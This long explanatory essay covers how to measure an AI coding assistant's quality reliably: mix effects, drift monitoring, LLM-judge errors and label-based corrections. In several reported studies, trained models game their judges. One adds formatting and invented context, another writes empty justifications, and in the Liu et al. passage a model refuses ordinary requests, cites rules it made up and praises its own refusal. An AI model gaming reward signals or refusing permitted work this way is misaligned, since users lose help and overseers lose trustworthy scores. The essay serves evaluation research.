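where pₖ is the pass rate for group k in the current month and wₖ is a fixed weight for that group. The weights add up to 1 and stay the same every month. In the opening example, giving easy and hard requests a weight of 0.5 each produces 61% in both months, so the apparent improvement disappears.

The company may also want to know how much of a rise came from the mix. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for this in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give its basic form, which splits the change into two parts:

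Mix effect = Σ (new share − old share) × (average of the old and new pass rates)

Rate effect = Σ (new pass rate − old pass rate) × (average of the old and new shares)

Each sum runs over the groups, and the two effects add up to the total change. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021*, which applies the method to births, interprets the mix effect as the difference that would result if only the groups' shares differed. In the opening example, the easy group contributes 0.2 × 78, or 15.6 points, and the hard group contributes −0.2 × 44, or −8.8 points. The mix effect is therefore 6.8 points, which is the whole rise, and the rate effect is zero.

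Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only each group's rate and share, not the individual records. The company could therefore calculate both effects without keeping its users' code.

### When every group declines but the total rises

A change in the mix can also hide a decline. Here the assistant gets slightly worse at both kinds of request while easy requests become more common:

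| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests passed | 390 of 500 (78%) | 532 of 700 (76%) |
| Hard requests passed | 220 of 500 (44%) | 123 of 300 (41%) |
| All requests passed | 610 of 1,000 (61%) | 655 of 1,000 (65.5%) |

This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox, after the British statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. According to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), Simpson did not think it was a paradox. It involves no contradiction, because the total is a weighted average and the weights have changed.

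Kitagawa's method splits the observed rise of 4.5 points into a mix effect of +6.9 and a rate effect of −2.4. The pass rate falls by 2.5 points (from 61% to 58.5%) when standardised to January's mix and by 2.3 points (from 67.8% to 65.5%) when standardised to June's. The rate effect is the average of these two changes.

The choice of weights matters much more when groups move in opposite directions. Suppose the pass rate rises by four points on easy requests and falls by four on hard ones. If the two groups have equal weights, the standardised rate doesn't change. It rises by 1.6 points if easy requests get 70% of the weight and falls by 1.6 if they get 30%. The company should therefore choose the weights in advance and also report each group separately.

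*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training language models to be fairer about one attribute made them less fair about others. The totals showed no such effect, but separating the results by context revealed significant declines in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper connects this with Simpson's paradox, though some groups can get worse without lowering the total even when the mix is fixed, as in Li's pooled tests. A total can rise while every group declines only if the mix changes.

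### Choosing the groups

The company has to define its groups before looking at the results. Suppose the assistant has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks in any month, and someone labels the tasks it failed in January as hard and the rest as easy. The hard group's pass rate then rises from 0% in January to about 50% in June, and the easy group's falls from 100% to about 50%, even though the assistant has become no better or worse at either.

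Averaging past pass rates over many attempts would reduce this problem, but false passes would still make some tasks look easier than they are. If the judge's specificity on hard requests is only 0.30, those requests pass 80% of the time, though only 40% of the answers are good. They then look easier than the easy requests, which pass 78% of the time.

Difficulty ratings are safer when they aren't derived from the results themselves. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) estimates difficulty from fixed features of a task, such as how many separate places in the code the fix changes, and proposes reporting scores by difficulty quartile. But a new request from a user has no reference fix to measure, so the company would need features it can see in advance, such as the size of the project. *CurveShift* (2026), which examines whether models progress differently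 on easy and hard problems, excluded the benchmark LiveBench partly because its tasks lacked clean, independent difficulty ratings.

Standardising by well-chosen groups does not correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. With the judge whose specificity is 0.90 on easy requests and 0.30 on hard ones, if the share of hard requests rises from 50% to 70%, true quality falls from 60% to 52%, but the pass rate rises from 79% to 79.4%. Standardising removes that small rise, but not the false passes, which make up more than half of all passes on hard requests. The company therefore has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group.

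Reweighting also can't correct for a type of request that is missing from one of the periods. If 10% of June's requests involve a programming language that nobody used in January, the company has no January pass rate to compare them with. It can standardise the types of request that occur in both months and report the new one separately. Rare types are a milder problem, because their pass rates are imprecise. A pass rate of 40% on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks has a 95% interval of about 14 points either way, so a small change there may be noise.

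Even a correct calculation doesn't explain why a group's pass rate changed. Requests within the easy group may become easier, and Kitagawa's method will count the effect as part of the rate effect. The results by date from Thomas and colleagues suggest that such changes within a group are common. A more lenient judge can also produce a positive rate effect. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, a U.S. study of death rates, similarly warns that the decomposition is arithmetic and does not identify a mechanism.

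### Monitoring quality as the inputs shift

To standardise, the company must know which groups matter. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect a fall in quality without defining any groups. The method combines a few true labels with many labels from another model.

The method tracks the running risk, which for right-or-wrong answers is the average error rate since monitoring began. In the main experiments, one item with a true label and 15 without labels arrive at each step. A labelling model predicts the right answer for all 16, and the monitor counts an error wherever the deployed model disagrees with the prediction. The labelled item then corrects for the labelling model's mistakes:

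estimated error rate = η × (predicted error rate on the 15 unlabelled items) + (true error on the labelled item) − η × (predicted error on the labelled item)

Here η sets how much the estimate relies on the labelling model. Suppose η is 1 and the labelling model disagrees with 3 of the 15 unlabelled answers, a rate of 0.20. If the labelled answer is wrong but the labelling model agrees with it, the estimate for that step is 0.20 + 1 − 0, or 1.20. A true error rate can't exceed 1, but the estimates are right on average over many steps. The researchers choose η from the previous 60 steps, relying more on the labelling model when its predicted errors have matched the true ones.

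The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the running risk exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. Like Li's betting test, it limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often someone checks it. In most of the experiments, that limit was 25%, which is rather high for a company that would stop or retrain a model after an alarm.

In one experiment, a small language model answered questions from several benchmarks, and harder questions began to arrive at step 200. The running risk crossed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The alarm came earlier with better labelling models, on average at step 509 with the weakest one and 450 with GPT-4.1. In an image-classification test, the error rate crossed the limit at step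 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about 800, while a method without any new true labels raised none during the test.

The gains are modest. Even with GPT-4.1, the alarm came about 170 steps after the problem became large enough to count. Part of the delay comes from the need for strong evidence. Averaging over the whole run also makes the running risk slow to cross the limit in the first place. If the error rate jumps from 30% to 50% at step 200 and the tolerance is five points, the running risk takes another 67 steps to cross the limit, or 667 if the jump comes at step 2,000.

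The guarantee holds however the inputs shift and however accurate the labelling model is, provided that the labels are correct and that the labelled and unlabelled items at each step are random samples of the inputs arriving then. Old anchors can't replace the new labels, because the labelling model may make different mistakes on new inputs. A sample of users' complaints wouldn't work either, because it would contain too many bad answers.

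An alarm means that users are getting more wrong answers, which can happen even if the model hasn't become worse. In the question-answering experiment, the model stayed the same and the extra errors came from harder questions. The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when the assistant gets worse at every kind of request, as in the January and June example, because the overall error rate may still fall if easy requests become more common. The company would need separate monitors for easy and hard requests to detect that decline.

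## Checking the checker with other automated tests

When its pass rate rises, the coding company can run more automated checks before paying engineers to reread answers. Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a diagnosis of this kind, prompted by a training run whose result looked too good.

Su's team trained four language models with four mixes of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. One reward came from a GPT-4o judge, which graded answers to factual questions by comparing them with the correct answers. The training questions for this reward came from a dataset called HotpotQA. The team also tested the models on 150 questions from SimpleQA, a dataset it never used in training. In the run that trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, the share of SimpleQA answers that the judge graded as correct stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then jumped to about 95%.

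The test questions were held out, but GPT-4o graded both the training answers and the test answers. A model that had learned to produce answers that GPT-4o graded highly could therefore score well on new questions too. Held-out questions protect against memorised answers, but not against adaptation to the judge.

### Sibling runs, reference matching and repeated judging

The other 15 runs looked normal, even though they used the same judge and test questions. A more lenient judge or an easier test should have raised their scores too, so both explanations were unlikely. The comparison couldn't show whether the odd run had learned something or had found a weakness in the judge, though a sudden jump in one run out of 16 made Su suspicious.

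Su then searched each answer for the correct answer or its main words, a check called reference matching. The published percentages, from a sample taken at the end of training, correspond to these counts out of 150 answers:

| Model | Judge says correct | Contains the reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 47 | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 7 | 15 | 5 |
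| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The judge passed 31.3% of the suspect model's answers, but only 6.7% of all its answers contained the reference. Seven answers met both conditions, the same number as before training. All of the apparent gain therefore came from answers that lacked the reference, which rules out a real improvement close in size to the rise in the judge's pass rate.

Reference matching also makes mistakes: it rejects correct answers in unexpected words and accepts wrong answers that happen to mention the right name. It disagreed with the judge about some answers from the normal runs too, but the judge had passed only one or two answers there that lacked the reference, compared with 40 for the suspect model. Su does not explain why the final sample scored 31.3% when the training curve had reached about 95%, which is a bigger gap in the evidence.

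To check whether the judge was erratic, Su had it grade the same answers five times. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time. This ruled out random noise in the grading but not bias, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time would also look reliable in this test.

### Reformatting the same answers

On HotpotQA, 59% of the suspect model's answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context". To test whether formatting was influencing the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, then had the judge grade them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the rewriting.

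| Answers from | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
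| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the normal models' scores by 7 to 17 points, so the judge seems to reward structure for its own sake. Su argues that the suspect model gained nothing because it had already learned the style the judge scores highest. Three of the suspect model's four results fit that explanation, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the rewriting.

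Su also does not report reference matches for the reformatted answers, so the test cannot rule out that GPT-4o or GPT-5 corrected some facts while reformatting. Even if they corrected nothing, formatting explains only part of the rise. It added 12 to 15 points to the original model's SimpleQA score, but the suspect model scored 26 points higher than the original. The invented context or the extra length may account for the rest.

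The judge was exploited even though it had been given the correct answer throughout. Su's team replaced the judge's long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem since. But the problem had appeared in only one run out of 16. If the new judge were just as easy to exploit, there would still be about a 28% chance that 20 further runs would all look normal.

A company could run the reformatting test on its own judge before any training, as long as it tests the judge the way it will use it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, choosing the formatted version 53% of the time on a subset of 30 pairs, close to the 57% average of two human annotators. Someone relying on that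 result might have trusted GPT-4o to grade single answers, a task in which Su found it easily swayed.

### A stronger judge with the same weakness

Su's team could also have had a different model grade the answers. This often works. In the medical training described earlier, a panel of three stronger models showed that the trained model was exploiting a weak rubric judge. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which using a different model as grader failed badly.

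One study treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and used its scores to train smaller judges. Some judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three language models against the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the models' responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

The judges that did not reason produced the familiar pattern, in which the small judge's scores climbed to the maximum and the gold-standard scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both sets of scores kept rising, and the gold-standard scores rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a company watching both would have concluded that the training had worked.

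The high scores did not reflect real quality. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. In all of them, the model refused an ordinary request, cited a rule it had made up for that request, and praised its own refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still gave high scores.

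The trick also worked on an unrelated judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the same model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the other two trained models did not reach the same level. But a version trained with a judge that compared pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again using adversarial outputs.

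A judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed answers would not have predicted these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, given rubrics from gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the gold standard about as well as the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 and 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet models trained against the reasoning judge ended up scoring well under the gold standard, while those trained against the judge without reasoning ended up scoring poorly.

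The small reasoning judges had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, which may explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that step, the gold-standard scores fell again as the models exploited the small judges. A second judge that resembles the training judge too closely may reward the same tricks. Imitation can't explain GPT-4.1's verdicts, though, because the researchers had not used that model to train the judges.

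### How many votes a panel is worth

Taking the majority verdict of many automated judges can reduce errors, but it helps less if the judges make mistakes on the same answers. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of nine fairly accurate judges would rarely be wrong.

Suppose two judges are each wrong about 20 of 100 answers. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong about 4 of the same answers. If both are wrong about 10, the correlation between their errors, φ (phi), is

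(0.10 − 0.20²) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.375

It would be 0 for independent errors and 1 if the judges always erred together. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.375 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.375), or 2.25 effective votes. Their average error rate on a sample is about as uncertain as that of two or three independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 2.7 here.

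In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured something close to that example. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

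All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Excluding one unstable method, better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

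Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

Newer models make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better answer in the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
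|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

An older and much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models tend to err together more often.

The panel with the most effective votes was not the most accurate. A panel has more effective votes when its judges' errors overlap less, so poor judges can score high if they make different mistakes. The number can even rise as decisions get worse. When Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels to simulate a mistake shared by part of a panel, the effective votes implied by the judges' verdicts rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while majority decisions became less reliable.

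A second judge would help the coding company much less if its errors had a correlation of 0.56 with the first judge's. The first judge passes 40 of 400 bad answers. A second judge with the same false-pass rate and independent errors would catch 36 of those 40. With a correlation of 0.56 on bad answers, it would catch only about 16.

Counting each judge's vote as a separate observation exaggerates the evidence. Pooling 134 systems' scores on the same tasks had the same effect in Rajan's audit. In one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, counting votes separately made a non-significant difference between two systems significant 28% of the time.

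Panels can still be useful, but they don't always beat their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed each of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

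### Training against a panel

When a panel of evaluators supplies the training reward, the errors they share can carry over to the model being trained. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics using the average verdict of four evaluators, one of which was the model itself. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept growing, much as it had with a single evaluator. The model had learned to write empty phrases of justification that most of the evaluators accepted.

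Shared errors can also make a generator too cautious. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a model already answered correctly. A strict majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of those 12 answers. After training, when tested on questions outside the training set, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

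Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal such losses. Models trained with a single strict judge withheld known answers on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with the same number of rejections assigned at random. Training with strict judges only moved the refusals to the kinds of question those judges doubted.

### Where an alarm can come from

Many companies use a panel of automated judges and send a person only the answers the judges disagree about. This misses every answer on which all the judges make the same mistake. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed numbers in true statements and asked three small models whether the results were true. Of the false statements that a stronger model could detect, all three accepted the same 15.9%, about three times as many as if their errors were independent.

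When the same three models also received a trusted source text, they never unanimously accepted one of these false statements. On a harder set of scientific claims, adding sources reduced unanimous false acceptance from 10 of 190 claims to none, although the judges' remaining errors were still correlated. Sources helped only with mistakes they could expose, and consulting one for every claim raised false acceptance of self-contradictory statements from 1.3% to 13.8%.

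Rentschler and Roberts likewise found that showing the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of training questions largely prevented the late collapse. Su's judge had the correct answer every time and still passed wrong ones, so it is safer to give the reference answer to a program that compares text than to put it in a model's prompt. Lyu and colleagues monitored their training runs with such a program, which played no part in the reward. It agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 answers, and in the other five it rejected correct answers that were in the wrong format.

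The coding company has no single correct text to search for, but it can run hidden tests, though audits have found gaps in test suites. It can also compare sibling runs, reformat answers and track how often a second judge rejects what the first one passes. A sudden jump in one run's pass rate, or growing disagreement between the judges, is a good reason to stop and read outputs. Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, since the second may just be stricter.

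When these checks find no problem, that is much weaker evidence. If several judges accept the same kind of bad answer, their verdicts look the same as they would for good answers, and adding another judge with the same weakness doesn't help. The weaknesses that judges share can also change during training, so the company has to keep measuring them, each time using labels from outside the panel. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two model judges looking for reward hacking agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled a small sample chosen to be difficult. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, but their verdict matched the human label in only 18.

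## Using human labels to correct a pass rate

Automated judges often make the same mistakes as one another, so the coding company also needs human labels. Its engineers can't label every answer, so they label a small random sample that the judge has also scored. This calibration set shows how often the judge is wrong, which lets the company estimate the true pass rate for all the answers.

Suppose the judge's specificity has fallen to 0.70, as in the first section's example, and the judge passes 69% of 10,000 answers. Engineers label another 200 answers drawn at random from the same month. Real samples are never this tidy, but here the results match the judge's true error rates exactly:

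| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Bad answers | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| All answers | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 114/120, or 0.95, and the specificity is 56/80, or 0.70.

### Running the identity backwards

The correction starts from the pass-rate identity:

p = (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0)

The company knows p and wants θ. Subtracting (1 − q0) from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives

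θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges.

With the new calibration set, the correction gives (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, or 60%. Before the judge changed, the pass rate was 61% and the correction gave (0.61 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, which is also 60%. The corrected figures show that the assistant has not improved.

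If the company skips the new labels and keeps using the old specificity of 0.90, the corrected pass rate is 0.59 / 0.85, or 69.4%. That is a false gain of more than nine points, while the uncorrected rate rose by only eight. Dividing by 0.85 is meant to restore the part of a real improvement that the judge's mistakes hide, but here there was no real improvement, so it enlarges a false one. An outdated calibration can therefore be worse than none, even though it looks more trustworthy.

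### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled ones:

θ = (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers) + (average of human label − judge's verdict)

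A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the difference for each answer is the human label minus the judge's. In the table, the judge passed 24 bad answers (−1 each) and failed 6 good ones (+1 each). The differences add up to −18, or −0.09 per labelled answer, so the estimated pass rate is 69% − 9% = 60%.

A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

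θ = (human pass rate on labelled answers) + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method. Fiedler shows that setting it to 1/J gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, so all three methods use the same formula with different weights on the judge.

The three methods give the same answer here because the judge passed 69% of both the labelled and unlabelled samples. If it had passed 72% of the unlabelled answers, the estimate would have risen to 64.6% with Rogan–Gladen, 63% with the basic method, and about 62% with the tuned method (with λ at about 0.7).

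The best multiplier depends on why the two pass rates differ. If the labelled answers are a random sample from the same month, the difference is due to chance, and the judge gives only an imperfect estimate of how unrepresentative the sample is, so a small λ is best. If the labels come from an earlier month, the difference may reflect a real change in quality that looks smaller than it is because of the judge's errors. Estimating the full change then requires the larger multiplier, 1/J.

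### How precise a corrected rate is

A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons: the judge scored only a sample of answers, and people labelled only a sample of those the judge's error rates depend on. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the variance is roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of unlabelled answers the judge scored, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term, which makes up less than 4% of the total in the example, so another million verdicts would barely narrow the interval. Adding human labels to the calibration set would narrow it more.

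The division by J² is what makes the correction unstable with a weak judge. It multiplies the margin of error by 1/J, which is 1.2 for the original judge and 5 for one with a J of 0.2. Chen and colleagues, whose paper supplied the pass-rate identity, give variance formulas for all three methods. With true quality at 60%, 10,000 judge verdicts and 200 random labels, their formulas give these 95% margins, in percentage points:

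| Judge | J | Rogan–Gladen | Basic prediction-powered | Tuned | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.90 | 0.85 | ±4.3 | ±3.8 | ±3.6 | ±6.8 |
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.70 | 0.65 | ±7.3 | ±5.3 | ±5.0 | ±6.8 |
| Sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.60 | 0.20 | ±34.3 | ±8.7 | ±6.7 | ±6.8 |

After the fall in specificity, the company would get a more precise estimate by using only the human labels than by applying Rogan–Gladen to the judge's verdicts. The tuned method avoids this problem because λ shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes less informative, so its estimate approaches the average of the human labels.

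Chen and colleagues prove that, with labels from the same population, the basic prediction-powered method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also tested the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Both judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the votes as labels, the tuned method's 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide and ruled out almost nothing. But a tenth of the votes was only 41 to 49 per pair of models. Those votes would give an interval about 25 points wide without any judge, so judges this weak added little or nothing.

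Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than 85% of the time when half the answers are good, and about 93% of the time when 90% are good. They also show how to narrow the interval by running a pilot with about ten good and ten bad answers, then choosing how many of each to label. But nobody knows which answers are good until someone has labelled them, and picking them by the judge's verdict would distort the estimated error rates unless the company reweighted the results.

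### Reusing labels when quality changes

Labels are expensive, so the company wants to collect them once and use them every month. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels even if true quality changes, provided the judge's error rates do not. Suppose the assistant improves from 60% to 70% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.95 and 0.70. The pass rate rises to 75.5%, and the correction with the old labels gives (0.755 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, or 70%.

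Basic prediction-powered inference with the same old labels would subtract nine points and give 66.5%. A better assistant writes fewer bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake, so the judge now overstates quality by only 5.5 points. Each method assumes that something different stays the same between the labelled answers and the new ones:

| Estimate | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Old human labels alone | True quality |
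| Basic prediction-powered inference | The average gap between human labels and judge's verdicts |
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |

In simulations, Lee and colleagues kept true quality at 50% for the new answers and varied it from 25% to 75% for the labelled ones. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. This is an important advantage for a company whose assistant keeps changing, but the simulations kept the judge's error rates constant.

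### One calibration set for several models

Lee and colleagues justify that assumption by noting that companies usually apply the same judge and prompt to both sets of answers. Fiedler tested it by using labels for one model's answers to correct another model's score. The test used the MMLU-Pro biology questions from the first section, with the benchmark's answer key in place of human labels. On those questions, the judge rejected far more of Gemma 3 12B's correct answers than of Qwen 2.5 7B's.

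Fiedler calculated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. Gemma's pass rate was 69.9%, so its corrected accuracy was (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.395 + 0.988 − 1), or about 24%. Its true accuracy was 76.6%. The comparison between the models came out badly wrong:

| Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
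| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, each model's own labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared calibration made the wrong answer much worse, and its interval still excluded zero. With separate labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was too imprecise to be useful because J was only 0.09 for Gemma. The tuned method got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. All of these figures come from one random split of the questions into calibration and test sets, so that miss may be due to chance.

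Fiedler also derives the size of the error that mismatched calibration causes:

error in θ = [θ × (actual q1 − assumed q1) − (1 − θ) × (actual q0 − assumed q0)] / assumed J

The same formula gives the error from the company's stale calibration. The company assumed a specificity of 0.90 when the actual value was 0.70, so the error is 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.85, or 9.4 percentage points. Using labels from another month therefore causes the same kind of error as using labels from another model.

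Lee and colleagues and Fiedler agree on the mathematics. Their results differ because of one assumption, that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it. The evidence from earlier sections is mostly against this assumption. Zhou and colleagues, for example, put one judge's specificity at 68% for a weak model and 17% for a stronger one. If the judge's sensitivity were 95% for both, and the stronger model were right 60% of the time, correcting the stronger model's score with human labels on the weak model's answers would give 92%.

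Shared calibration can mislead even when the error rates look similar for both models. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen (interval 3.0 to 15.6), when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. The tuned method with separate labels put Gemma 0.7 points behind, with an interval that included zero. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference between the two values, and make weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

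### What makes a calibration stale

When the judge changes but the assistant and its requests stay the same, the company does not need new human labels. It can have the new judge score the same 200 labelled answers, then recalculate the error rates. Li's proposed anchor test can show when to do this. Li notes that work on correcting judges usually treats their errors as fixed, so someone has to check whether they have changed.

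When the assistant changes, only new labels will do, because old labelled answers, like old anchors, can't reveal adaptation.

The calibration can also become outdated when neither model has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people as the cases it scores change, for instance because users behave differently or the company has changed its policies. As with easy and hard requests, the remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for each group. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group's pass rate and then combining the results, which requires enough labels from every group.

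The safest approach is to label a fresh random sample from every period and version the company wants to compare. The labels then come from the right population, so the company can use the more precise tuned method, and Rogan–Gladen loses its main advantage.

### Why labelling only the passes is not enough

Passed answers are the ones that reach users, so it is tempting to label only those. Chen and colleagues' analysis shows what this leaves out. True quality has two parts:

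θ = p × (share of passes that are good) + (1 − p) × (share of fails that are good)

In the example, 114 of the 138 labelled passes were good, or 82.6%. Multiplying this by the 69% pass rate gives 57%, the share of all answers that were good and passed. Labels on passes don't show how many of the 31% of answers that failed were good, so with those labels alone, θ could be anywhere from 57% (if none were) to 88% (if all were). Of the 62 labelled fails, 6 were good, which adds three points and brings θ to 60%.

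Labelling only the passes can also make a change in the judge look like an improvement in the assistant. Suppose the assistant's true quality stays at 60% and the judge's specificity at 0.90, but an update raises the judge's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.95. The pass rate rises from 52% to 61%, and the share of passes that are good rises from 92% to 93%, even though the assistant hasn't improved. The change in the judge is clear only from the fails, where the share of good answers drops from 25% to under 8%.

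Labels on passes alone also can't give the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad answers that the judge passes. In the table, that rate is 30% (24 of 80), and calculating it requires knowing how many bad answers the judge rejected. The share of passes that are bad, 17% (24 of 138), is still useful because it is the share of bad answers among those that users receive.

### How many labels a judge can save

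A judge's value in these methods comes from reducing the number of human labels, and that reduction has a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method based on a random labelled sample and pass/fail verdicts can make the labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the original judge, ρ² is 0.73, so 200 labels are worth at most about 740. After the fall in specificity, ρ² is 0.47 and they are worth about 380. Running the judge on more answers cannot raise this limit.

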